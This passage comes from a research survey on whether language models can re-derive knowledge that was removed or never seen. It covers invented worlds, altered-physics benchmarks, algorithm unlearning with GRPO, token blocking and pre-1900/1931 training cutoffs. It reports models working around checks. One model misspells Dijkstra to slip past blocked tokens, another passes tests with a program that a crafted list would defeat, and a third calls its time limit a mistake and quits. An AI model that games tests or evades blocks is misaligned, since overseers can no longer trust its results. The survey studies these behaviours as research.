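GPT-3.5 seems to have made the inference during training, since it did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, again without written reasoning. So if a model immediately answers a question about a real subject correctly after filtering, it may have inferred the answer rather than learned it from a document the filter missed. In an invented world, the experimenters can rule out a missed document because they know that no document stated the answer.

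Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse inference, from a general description to examples of it. They used three fictitious chatbots: Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing the chatbots, but no example conversations. Then they showed each model a conversation in which it appeared to have behaved like one of the three, and asked the model its name.

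After one or more replies in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, but it had already given that name 49% of the time before seeing any replies. It did not reliably recognise the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini recognised none of the three. The evidence for this kind of inference therefore comes from one chatbot and one model.

A second experiment is more relevant to removal. The researchers trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels. A copy that had read the descriptions of the chatbots took four rounds to reach the point where about 50% of its words began with vowels, while a copy that had not read them took seven. If this holds more widely, a description that survives a filter could help someone later teach the model the missing skill, even if the model cannot use the description on its own.

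Neither study let the models reason in writing, but Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) let Gemini 2.5 Flash do so in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned the model on new facts, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train it to recall and combine those facts in a chain of thought. The model could then draw conclusions that no training document stated. For example, such a model can conclude that dogs are warm-blooded after learning separately that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded. It did about as well on questions of this type as a model with the whole training set in its prompt. The skill also carried over to a second set of facts that the reinforcement learning had not covered.

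Plain reversals remained difficult. A model that has learned to describe an invented celebrity when given the name often cannot produce the name when given the description. The trained model scored above chance by suggesting names and checking each one, but its checks were unreliable, and it scored well below a model that had the facts in its prompt.

An invented corpus should state each fact in both directions, for example that brell and tavil make ambrin and that ambrin comes from brell and tavil. Otherwise the model may fail because it cannot recall a fact in reverse, and the experimenters will mistake this for a failure of reasoning. They should also repeat the test with the retained observations in the prompt. A model that finds the law there, but not from memory, can do the reasoning but has trouble recalling the observations.

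### Renamed worlds and altered laws

Changing the names in facts about the real world is quicker than writing a large invented world by hand. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, drew 161,000 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and turned them into two matching sets of more than 6,000 documents. One set uses the real names. In the other, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The facts connect in the same way in both sets, so a question needs the same reasoning in both, but a model can answer it from memory only when the names are real.

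The researchers call the difference in scores the *knowledge advantage gap*. They wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require combining two or more facts. Without documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real names and almost 0 on the invented ones, which confirms that the renaming worked. When the models received all the relevant documents, mixed with some irrelevant ones, they did as well in the invented world as in the real one, or slightly better. So the models could reason about unfamiliar names once they had the facts.

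Finding those facts was harder. A single search for documents raised the scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them, by 4 points for GPT-5 mini. Alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5 mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gu and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the search system, which is itself built on a language model and found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar.

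A re-derivation study could borrow the pairing, but changing the names does little to disguise a scientific law. If a model reads about a force that weakens with the square of the distance, it will probably connect it to gravity, whatever the text calls the force. Researchers have to change the law as well as the names to rule out recall.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) creates invented laws by altering 12 real laws of physics. It treats each formula as a tree of numbers and operations and changes parts of it, for example by turning a square into a cube or an addition into a multiplication. An easy law has one or two changes, and its medium and hard versions add more. This produced 108 laws that don't hold in the real universe, so a model that recites the textbook version gets the answer wrong.

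The model runs simulated experiments. For gravity, it chooses two masses and a distance, gets the resulting force, and repeats until it can submit a formula. In the harder settings, the experiments return only the force's effects, such as the motion of an object, and the model has to work out the force using other equations from the prompt. Each law has three settings, which makes 324 tasks in total. A submission counts as correct if its structure matches that of the hidden law.

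GPT-5 scored highest of the 11 models, with 72.9% overall. It solved 92.4% of the easy laws in the simplest setting but only 29.9% of the hard laws in the most complex one. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 5.3%. Even slight noise in the measurements sharply reduced accuracy. Access to a code interpreter helped the weaker models but made some of the stronger ones worse, because they stopped exploring too soon after finding a formula that fitted well.

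NewtonBench uses laws close in form to familiar ones and gives the model the quantities that matter. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) removes both aids. Its 22 simulated worlds have features such as invisible particles, an extra dimension or a force that changes over time. A model places test particles, observes how they move, and submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. To pass, the program must be accurate on new particles, and the explanation must score at least 0.9 out of 1 from an AI judge using an expert's marking guide.

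Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five. It and GPT-5.5 mostly failed in worlds where something important was hidden. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of any model but passed fewer worlds than Opus 4.7 (36% within five attempts), which suggests that it sometimes fitted the data without finding the principle. A re-derivation test that scored only predictions would give full credit for that. Progress between versions was fast. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also released in 2026, passed about 2% on a single attempt.

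Models often fail these tests for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the law. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined the failures of a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In about a quarter of them, the model recognised that the evidence contradicted its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. In many others, it misread its own data or invented results. The researchers built a tool that records each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it and shows the record to the model. The tool raised Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on NewtonBench from 37.7% to 53.0%. On a test closer to the fictional chemistry, where the model must find the formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction, its score rose from 87.7% to 90.1%. None of the models tested was among the strongest of late 2026, so these figures probably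 understate what the best models can do.

Altered-law tests are easier than re-derivation in one way and harder in another. They are easier because the model can run new experiments, whereas a model trying to recover removed knowledge may have only what it remembers. They are harder because the model's knowledge of real physics leads it towards the wrong formula, while in a removal experiment the surrounding knowledge leads it towards the right one. A team that invents its own laws could measure this second effect by including a few unaltered ones. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes such a control, a room with ordinary physics alongside 14 scenes that each change one law. A model that reports a strange law in the ordinary room is guessing at what the experimenters want.

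### Small, clean worlds

The fictional chemistry is tidier than a real science, which makes re-derivation easier. It has seven substances, two rules and no mistaken observations, and nearly every sentence in the corpus bears on the answer. A real chemist has to decide which of many measurements matter and which are wrong. Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their much richer worlds, which contain few particles and no errors beyond a little random noise.

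Sparse connections between facts have the opposite effect. A real result can usually be reached by many routes, as the sundial rule can. An invented world has only the routes its makers thought of, and it has no neighbouring sciences to supply analogies. The model also learns the invented facts only in a short round of fine-tuning, whereas it has seen the facts of real chemistry in many contexts. *Connecting the Dots* raises a similar uncertainty about real training data. Such data buries the useful evidence among irrelevant documents, but it is also more varied, which might help.

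So a score from an invented world could overestimate or underestimate how well a model would do on a real subject, and the world's makers can't easily tell which. A success still shows that a model can find a law that no document stated. A failure is weaker evidence, since the model might have succeeded with more related knowledge to work from.

Researchers can test how much the tidiness matters by varying it. They could expand the fictional chemistry from 7 substances to 70, add more rules, put some false reports in the laboratory notes, and mix in a large body of ordinary text. If the twin's success rate barely changes with these additions, the result is more likely to hold for a real subject. If the rate drops sharply after the first false report, the score from the clean version is weak evidence about anything else.

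## Suppressing knowledge in a trained model: the algorithm experiment

Training a twin takes few resources when the subject is invented, but for a famous algorithm it would mean filtering an enormous body of text and training from scratch. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* instead uses unlearning, much as Yang had proposed, to suppress one algorithm at a time.

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 10 algorithms, and its abstract put the successes first. The strongest model reinvented 50% of the algorithms without hints, 70% with a general hint and 90% with step-by-step instructions. The latest version covers 20 algorithms and is less upbeat. It describes models as "recovering" algorithms rather than reinventing them, and it emphasizes that they failed to recover nearly half without hints.

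The latest version uses three models. Two are variants of a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not. The third, Google's Gemma-4-12B, also reasons at length. Unlearning each of the 20 algorithms separately in each model took 60 runs. The researchers did each run only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if the runs were repeated.

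### Training a model to stop answering

Suppose the target is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest routes through a network such as a road map. The researchers wrote 40 to 60 questions that the model should no longer be able to answer. Some name the algorithm and ask about it. Others describe a problem and ask for a method, such as a way to find the shortest path when no link has a negative length.

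Unlearning starts with a *cold start*, in which the model is trained on about 3,000 example replies that show no knowledge of the algorithm. To make each example, the researchers replace the algorithm's name in a question with a random string and put the question to the original model, which doesn't recognize the string. Then they swap the real name back into the question and the reply. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the model to respond to "Dijkstra" as it would to a meaningless word.

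Reinforcement learning follows the cold start. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and an AI judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An answer earns 1 only if it reveals nothing about the algorithm, contains no misspelled or made-up algorithm names, and is readable. Without the last two conditions, the model could earn the reward by changing a letter in Dijkstra's name or by writing gibberish. The training method, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the same question. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1, the average is 0.25, and the training makes those four more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 earn 0, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from them. The cold start is necessary because almost every answer from the original model would earn 0.

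The researchers also tried to keep the model from merely learning to open with a refusal. They began its reasoning with a short phrase saying that it remembers the algorithm, and the model had to continue from there. To protect its other abilities, they trained it at the same time on about 20,000 general examples. In the April version, they compared GRPO with three other methods on three algorithms. All four reached forgetting rates above 96%, but GRPO reduced coding ability the least. The average score on a coding benchmark fell from 45.2 to 42.7 with GRPO, and to between 37.7 and 41.5 with the others.

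The reward in this training depends on what the model writes, regardless of what its weights still contain, and the judge does not distinguish recalling an algorithm from deriving it. If the model were asked for a shortest-path method and worked out Dijkstra's algorithm from scratch, it would receive a reward of 0. So the unlearning also discourages re-derivation, which the experiment later tests.

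### What the forgetting probes measure

To check the removal, the researchers asked each unlearned model about 50 new questions, some open and some multiple-choice with an "I am not sure" option. A judge model assessed each response five times. The *forgetting rate* is the share of assessments that found no knowledge of the target. It averaged 96% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 94% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 90% for Gemma-4-12B.

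These high rates are easier to reach than they look. The judge is told to count the algorithm as forgotten if the model seems never to have studied it, or if the response doesn't contain enough information to tell. A refusal therefore counts as forgetting, and the model has just been trained extensively to refuse. Some test questions also closely resemble training questions. For example, both sets include nearly the same question about which algorithm finds the shortest path when all weights are non-negative. A high forgetting rate shows that the training worked on questions of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model would produce during a long attempt at a programming problem.

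Dijkstra's algorithm was the hardest to suppress. Its forgetting rates were 72.1%, 82.0% and 73.8% for the three models, so for two of them about a quarter of the assessments still showed some knowledge of it. A model that later recovers the algorithm may well be remembering it rather than re-deriving it.

### The programming task

One of the tasks for Dijkstra's algorithm includes a small example network with five nodes. Its one-way links are 1→2 (length 10), 1→3 (5), 2→4 (1), 3→2 (2), 3→5 (9) and 5→4 (4), and the program must find the shortest distance from node 1 to every other node. Dijkstra's algorithm repeatedly picks the nearest node that it has not yet visited and checks whether going through that node shortens any other route:

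| Nearest unvisited node | Distance from node 1 | Effect on the other distances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Node 2 gets 10, node 3 gets 5 |
| 3 | 5 | Node 2 falls to 7, node 5 gets 14 |
| 2 | 7 | Node 4 gets 8 |
| 4 | 8 | None |
| 5 | 14 | None, since reaching node 4 this way would take 18 |

Each distance is final once the algorithm picks the node, because no link has a negative length and so a detour through a more distant node cannot shorten the route to the nearest one. The running time grows with $n^2$ for $n$ nodes. An older method, Bellman-Ford, goes through all the links repeatedly, and its running time on a dense network grows with $n^3$.

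The model must submit a Python program. To set the time limit, the researchers timed a reference version of the target algorithm on each test case, took the slowest average and added a tenth of a second. They prompted the model to derive a new approach, not adapt an existing one. Each algorithm's problem has eight variants, some with a different story. In one, the network consists of altars joined by leylines. The researchers ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level, and each attempt could last up to 20 rounds. After a failed submission, a *verifier* explains what went wrong without giving the solution. By default, the verifier is the same unlearned model in a second role.

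There are three hint levels: no hint, a general hint (level 1) and a step-by-step description (level 2). The general hints differ in how much they reveal. The one for Dijkstra's algorithm is to pick the nearest unvisited node at each step, which is the algorithm's central idea. The one for Strassen's algorithm, a fast way to multiply matrices (square grids of numbers in this task), is only to split each matrix into quarters and look for a way to use fewer than eight smaller multiplications. The hard part is finding a way to do it with seven, and the model gets those formulas only at level 2. Success at level 1 is therefore much stronger evidence that the model re-derived the algorithm for Strassen than for Dijkstra.

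Automatic tests can also accept the wrong program. Moore voting, another of the 20 algorithms, finds the item that fills more than half of a list while storing only one candidate and one counter. The counter goes up when the next item matches the candidate and down when it doesn't. When the counter is at zero, the next item becomes the candidate. Gemma-4-12B once submitted a program that instead checked 64 positions chosen by a fixed formula. The program would work on almost any ordinary list, but someone who knew the formula could build a list that defeats it. It passed the tests, and the researchers rejected it only because they read every accepted submission.

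### What the models recovered

The *recovery rate* is the share of attempts that reach the target, and *coverage* is the share of the 20 algorithms that a model reaches at least once. Coding scores come from LiveCodeBench and maths scores from AIME25, both standard benchmarks. After unlearning, these scores are averages over the 20 unlearned copies of each model.

| | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
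|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate | 96% | 94% | 90% |
| Coverage without hints, original model | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| Coverage without hints, after unlearning | 50% | 30% | 55% |
| Coding score, before and after | 55.2, 49.6 | 35.1, 36.3 | 71.8, 65.8 |
| Maths score, before and after | 81.3, 77.1 | 47.4, 44.4 | 82.2, 68.0 |

Without hints, nine of the 20 algorithms were not recovered by any of the three models. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average recovery rate fell from 80.7% before unlearning to 30.1% afterwards, so it often needed several attempts even for the algorithms it could still recover.

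Unlearning damaged some copies much more severely than the averages in the table suggest. The copy of Gemma-4-12B that lost the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform, a step in decompressing text, fell from 82.2 to 45.6 in maths and from 71.8 to 55.0 in coding. The copy that lost the Hungarian algorithm, which assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, fell to 53.3 in maths and 51.9 in coding. If either copy fails to reinvent its missing algorithm, the reason may only be that unlearning made it a worse programmer.

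### Using the hints to explain failures

A model can fail because it never finds the key idea, or because it can't turn the idea into a working program. The hints help separate these causes, since a step-by-step description supplies the idea and leaves only the programming.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking lacked only the idea behind Moore voting. It never found the method without hints but succeeded in every attempt with step-by-step instructions. In the April version, even the general hint was enough in 87.5% of attempts.

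Hierholzer's algorithm finds a route that uses every link in a network exactly once and returns to its starting point. Given step-by-step instructions, the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts, compared with 50% for the original model. There was a similar gap for KMP, the text-search algorithm. In the April version, the unlearned model followed the instructions successfully in 18% of attempts. The original model, tested for the latest version, succeeded every time.

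The instructions contain the idea, so its absence can't explain these failures. Unlearning may have damaged programming skills that the method needs, or it may have taught the model to avoid writing the method down. It did cause some general damage. The copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that lost Hierholzer's algorithm scored 46.6 on coding, the lowest of the 20 unlearned copies, while the original scored 55.2. But that loss seems too small to explain a fall from 50% to 4.7%.

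Some failures are uninformative because the original model failed too. Before unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never solved the Strassen task without hints, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved the Dijkstra task in only 2.3% of attempts. Both models had surely read about these algorithms, so remembering an algorithm is not always enough to write a program that meets the time limit.

Detailed instructions can make a model perform worse. The original Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved the Hungarian task in 44.5% of attempts without hints but in only 1.6% with step-by-step instructions. The researchers suggest that the model recalls a familiar program when it has no hints, but follows the description line by line and makes mistakes when it has them. A fair comparison therefore tests the unlearned model and the original at the same hint level.

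In a few cases, the unlearned model did better in that comparison. With step-by-step instructions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered the inverse Burrows-Wheeler transform in 37.5% of attempts after unlearning, compared with 0.8% before, and Hierholzer's algorithm in 18.8%, compared with none. Unlearning therefore changed more than the model's knowledge of the target, though the experiment does not establish why recovery improved. Perhaps removing a partly learned program made the model follow the instructions more closely.

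The April version also tested whether reinforcement learning on the tasks themselves, with a reward for better programs, would help Qwen3-4B-Thinking. With step-by-step instructions for Strassen's algorithm, the model went from solving none of the eight problem variants to solving five. On KMP without hints, its programs were already correct but too slow, and training cut their average running time from 2.12 to 1.80 seconds, which was still too slow to count. On Moore voting without hints, it never produced a successful program, so the training had nothing to reinforce. Training seems to improve a method the model already has more readily than it helps the model find a missing idea.

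### Blocking the names

The researchers also ran a simpler experiment that did not change the models' weights. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every token that could come next, and the researchers set this probability to zero for tokens that begin the names of algorithms. When they blocked the usual spelling of Dijkstra, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote "Dijsktra", and when they blocked that, it wrote "DJikstra". They searched for such evasions in up to three rounds and ended with 42 blocked tokens for the Dijkstra task.

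On average across four models, blocking the names lowered the recovery rate without hints by 23.2 percentage points and lowered coverage from 98.8% to 92.5%. The drops were slight for simple algorithms such as Euclid's and largest for harder ones such as Stoer-Wagner, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 69.5% to zero on this task, and Gemma-4-12B fell from 93% to zero.

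The weights had not changed, so both models still contained everything they had learned about Stoer-Wagner, yet they failed all 128 attempts. This shows that a model can contain knowledge it is unable to access, so failure after unlearning does not prove that the knowledge was removed.

Part of the drop may be a side effect of the blocking. The blocked tokens for Dijkstra include the single letters "d" and "f", which a program may well need for variable names. General ability also fell, by an average of 3.7 points in coding and 6 in maths. But side effects of this size can't easily explain a fall from 93% to zero.

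The two larger models of the four, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, recovered every algorithm at least once with the names blocked, although they had only 32 attempts at each. On Stoer-Wagner they succeeded in 31.2% and 68.8% of attempts. They seem to have had more ways to reach the same knowledge, so blocking one left others open. If that holds for unlearning too, a method that appears to work on a small model could fail on a larger one.

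### Feedback and repeated attempts

The verifier made a large difference to how often Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded, but not to what it could do:

| Feedback after a failed submission | Recovery rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 50% |
| From the unlearned model itself | 30.1% | 50% |
| From a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.6% | 50% |

Without feedback, the model's responses became shorter over successive rounds, which the researchers call *thought collapse*. In one attempt at the Dijkstra task, the model submitted Bellman-Ford, which exceeded the time limit. By round 10 it had decided that the limit must be a mistake, and in round 20 it submitted Bellman-Ford again and said it was done trying. With feedback, the model kept exploring for longer.

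The stronger verifier presumably knew all 20 algorithms, so it could have revealed a solution despite instructions not to. It probably revealed little, since coverage stayed at 50%.

Extra rounds also did little for coverage, which usually stopped rising after two to five rounds. With 128 attempts, Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached each of its 10 algorithms in the first round of at least one attempt. The researchers think that success depends mostly on an attempt's initial direction, which later rounds only refine. If so, a tester with a fixed budget learns more from many fresh starts than from a few long attempts. The same pattern could also appear if some algorithms were only partly removed, and the model quickly recovered those but never recovered the rest.

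### Whether recovery is an upper bound

The researchers treat an unlearned model's recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on its ability to reinvent the algorithm. Unlearning may leave some knowledge behind, which can only help the model, so a model that had never read about the algorithm should do no better. The researchers conclude from the low rates that current language models have limited ability to make foundational innovations in algorithms.

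An inability argument needs this kind of upper bound because it has to show that a model can do no better than some low level. But the reasoning works only if unlearning does not hold the model back. Suppose an undamaged model that had never read about an algorithm would reinvent it in 30% of attempts. Residual knowledge might add 10 points, while damage and learned avoidance might subtract 25. The measured rate would then be 15%, half the true rate, so it would not be an upper bound.

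Residual knowledge probably inflates the scores. *Can Large Language Models Truly Forget Scientific Claims?* tested existing unlearning methods on claims from the scientific literature and found that they suppressed the claims only superficially.

Models that reason at length have more chances to reveal hidden knowledge. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied a standard unlearning method to such models and tested them on the WMDP benchmark. The models' final answers suggested that they had forgotten the material, but in one 8-billion-parameter model, 19.7% of the written chains of thought still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right answer. Some of this may not be memory, since a model can sometimes rule out an option by general reasoning.

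Finding removed knowledge in a model's chain of thought also doesn't prove that the knowledge is still in the weights. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught a 7-billion-parameter model about 60 fictional authors, each with a distinctive phrase, and then made it unlearn them. When given the start of the phrase, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and 83% of its chains of thought. This gap could neither establish nor rule out knowledge in the weights, because how often the phrase appeared depended heavily on the text before it. When the researchers replaced the chain of thought with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights, the answer rate fell to 37%, a drop as large as the original gap. In a second training run, the same replacement raised the rate to 100%.

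The algorithm experiment is less exposed to this problem because its judge looked for forgotten knowledge in the chain of thought as well as the answer. However, the model's responses were limited to 2,048 tokens during reinforcement learning, compared with about 32,000 in the programming task, so training never penalised knowledge that appeared after the first 2,048 tokens.

One of the published successes looks a lot like memory. A copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking that had unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm spent three rounds on poor or slow methods. In the fourth, it wrote that it could meet the time limit by scanning all the unprocessed nodes for the nearest one instead of using a heap, a structure that gives quick access to the smallest item. Textbooks commonly present Dijkstra's algorithm in two forms, one with a heap and one with a plain scan. The model dismissed the heap before it had stated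 the method, so it had probably seen the method before.

Knowledge of related algorithms also makes re-derivation easier. Prim's algorithm, which finds the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, has almost the same structure as Dijkstra's. It also picks the nearest new point at every step, but it measures distance from the part of the network already connected, not from the starting point. The copy that unlearned Dijkstra's algorithm could still name Prim's and describe how it works. It should be able to under the boundary rule from *DUSK*, which keeps whatever the retained documents also contain, but Dijkstra's algorithm is then very easy to re-derive from Prim's.

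A check in the April version gives some evidence against residual knowledge. The researchers added a round of distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. Distillation should mostly fail to transfer knowledge that the unlearned model never puts into words, yet the same five of the ten algorithms remained recoverable without hints. The recovery rate for Gray codes, which order binary numbers so that neighbours differ in a single digit, fell from 70.3% to 39.1%, but the rate for Euclid's algorithm rose from 64.8% to 81.2%. The evidence is weak because a student model that starts with most of the original model's weights could keep the same traces of knowledge.

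Other effects push the scores down. In one failed attempt at the Dijkstra task, the model suggested processing the nodes in order of their current distance, which is the right idea. It then dropped the idea because it belonged to Prim's algorithm, and submitted Bellman-Ford again. The training on Dijkstra's algorithm had included questions about whether any shortest-path method is greedy (takes the best-looking step each time), and had rewarded the model for disclosing nothing. A model trained this way may well avoid greedy shortest-path methods, while one that had never read about Dijkstra's algorithm would have no reason to.

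Collateral damage also lowers the scores, as it did for some copies of Gemma-4-12B. Wang and colleagues found much worse damage in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which scored zero on all three of their reasoning benchmarks after one common unlearning method.

So the recovery rate could overstate or understate the model's true ability to re-derive an algorithm, and the experiment doesn't show which. The failures with step-by-step instructions suggest that the rate is too low for some algorithms, such as Hierholzer's. It is more likely too high for Dijkstra's algorithm, which had poor forgetting rates and a close relative that had not been removed. The successes with Euclid's algorithm are the most believable, because Qwen3-4B-Thinking showed no knowledge of it in the forgetting probes and the derivation takes only a few steps.

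### Small models and large ones

Another weakness in the conclusion about current language models is that the unlearned models were small. They had 4 to 12 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the researchers say it is unclear whether their findings extend to larger models.

Two AI models had very different results on the minimum spanning tree problem, which Prim's algorithm solves. In the April version, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never recovered Prim's algorithm without hints or with the general hint. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for the same problem. It is deterministic (it makes no random choices), and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had sought such an algorithm for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in a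 blog post, "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

AI models also contributed to two other papers from the same month. The ideas behind the main theorems of *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) developed in discussions with GPT-6 Astra. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about choosing a spanning tree so that no single link carries too much traffic. Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard to solve well, and the human authors refined and simplified both.

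These results refute the claim that current models in general have little ability to invent algorithms. They also avoid the problem of residual knowledge, since no model can remember a result that nobody had found. But they don't show how often a large model would recover an algorithm that researchers had removed. GPT-6.2 Astra could build on the existing literature on spanning trees, whereas a model in a removal experiment has lost part of what it would need. For instance, the parallel algorithm runs a shortened version of Prim's algorithm on many machines at once, and a model without Prim's algorithm would have to invent that first.

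Repeating the experiment on a much larger open-weight model would give a more direct answer. It would also test the unlearning harder, because in the name-blocking experiment the larger models were the ones that found other ways to access their knowledge.

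## Training a model on text from before a discovery

Unlearning leaves some doubt about what is still in the weights. A historical-cutoff model should avoid that doubt, because its makers train it from scratch on text from before a chosen date. They then describe to the model the evidence scientists had at the time and test whether it reaches the discovery that came next.

Disguising the question for an ordinary model would take much less work than training one on older text, but the model may still recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the other, as Einstein's theory reinterpreted Lorentz's. When the researchers replaced all the identifying names, the model's accuracy over five cases fell from 87% to 48%, no better than chance. It was still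 right every time on relativity, where it recognised $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$, the factor by which a moving clock runs slow, from the algebra alone.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of the experiment. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article by 张 (2026), he spoke at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and testing whether it can discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

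The cutoff year largely determines how hard it is to re-derive general relativity. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model with that cutoff would have to combine these ideas and find the equations that relate matter to curvature. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to find special relativity first.

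In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) expects language models to fail to re-derive general relativity. He distinguishes deduction, which draws consequences from premises, and induction, which generalises from many observations, from *abduction*, which proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very few observations to generalise from, mainly that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century faster than Newton's theory predicts. Zahavy concedes that a model given Einstein's premises could plausibly do the deductions, but he thinks it could not invent the premises. Testing this would require a capable model trained only on text from before Einstein's theory.

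In 2026 five researchers turned the idea into a protocol called the Einstein Test, which has four steps:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee picks a past breakthrough and assembles everything known before it. The system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without drawing attention to clues that only later proved crucial.
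4. The system may request experiments. Experts supply the result if the experiment was feasible at the time, and otherwise tell the system that it was not.

The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. The second step is expensive because each new breakthrough needs its own training run. The fourth is important because a model that can only read a fixed description of the evidence has a harder task than the scientists did. None of the experiments described below meets all four conditions.

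### GPT-1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, came closest to Hassabis's proposal with his project Machina Mirabilis. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends historical reconstructions as a test of AI in physics and cites the project as a recent attempt. Hla trained his 3.29-billion-parameter model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of text written before 1900.

The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the stages of training in order: training on general text, further training on physics texts, fine-tuning on physics examples, and reinforcement learning on contradictions. In the last stage, the model receives evidence that 19th-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, and has to reason about why the old theory fails. It earns rewards for its physics reasoning.

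The photoelectric effect is the release of electrons from a metal when light falls on it. If light is a continuous wave, brighter light should give each electron more energy. In fact brighter light releases more electrons, but the energy of the fastest ones depends only on the light's frequency. Einstein explained this in 1905 by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets of size $hf$, where $f$ is the frequency and $h$ is a constant. If an electron needs energy $W$ to escape from the metal, the most it can have left is

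$$K = hf - W.$$

GPT-1900 once suggested, in response to this evidence, that light breaks up into many separate pulses. 张 singles out this answer as close to the idea of light quanta, but reports that the model mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old physics without understanding it. Hla himself considers the model too small for meaningful reasoning.

Even the good answer may not be a re-derivation. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as a vast number of independent pulses in the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Newton's older theory described light as a stream of particles. A model trained on either could produce an answer that sounds like quantum theory by applying an old idea to the wrong problem. The new part of Einstein's explanation was the link between energy and frequency, so a strict marking scheme would require the formula or an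 equivalent statement in words.

The model card gives this version a physics score of 0.58 but doesn't explain the scale. It also says the weights come from the point in training where the evaluation score peaked. Choosing weights with the same test that supplies the final score tends to inflate that score. The card lists a later version as the best performer.

Prompts can also introduce hindsight. Hla gave GPT-1900 Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. Someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space feels the floor push upwards, exactly as if the lift were standing on Earth. A prompt that sets up this comparison already contains most of the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In the algorithm experiment, guidance like this would count as a general hint.

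Even a plain list of observations gives the model a hint, because it shows which puzzles matter. Physicists around 1900 had many unexplained results, and some turned out to be mistakes. The crucial evidence may also come after the cutoff. Philipp Lenard showed only in 1902 that the energy of electrons ejected by light does not depend on the light's brightness, so someone who knows the answer has to describe that result to a model whose training text ends in 1900. Experimenters could reduce the problem by quoting the original papers and mixing the important anomalies with unimportant or mistaken ones.

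Reinforcement learning carries the same risk. If whoever assigns the rewards prefers answers that resemble modern physics, thousands of small rewards can lead the model to the answer even if no document states it.

### Talkie

Talkie is a much larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tested whether it could learn to program, although its training text predates digital computers. They gave it a standard set of Python problems, with a few solved examples in each prompt, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked.

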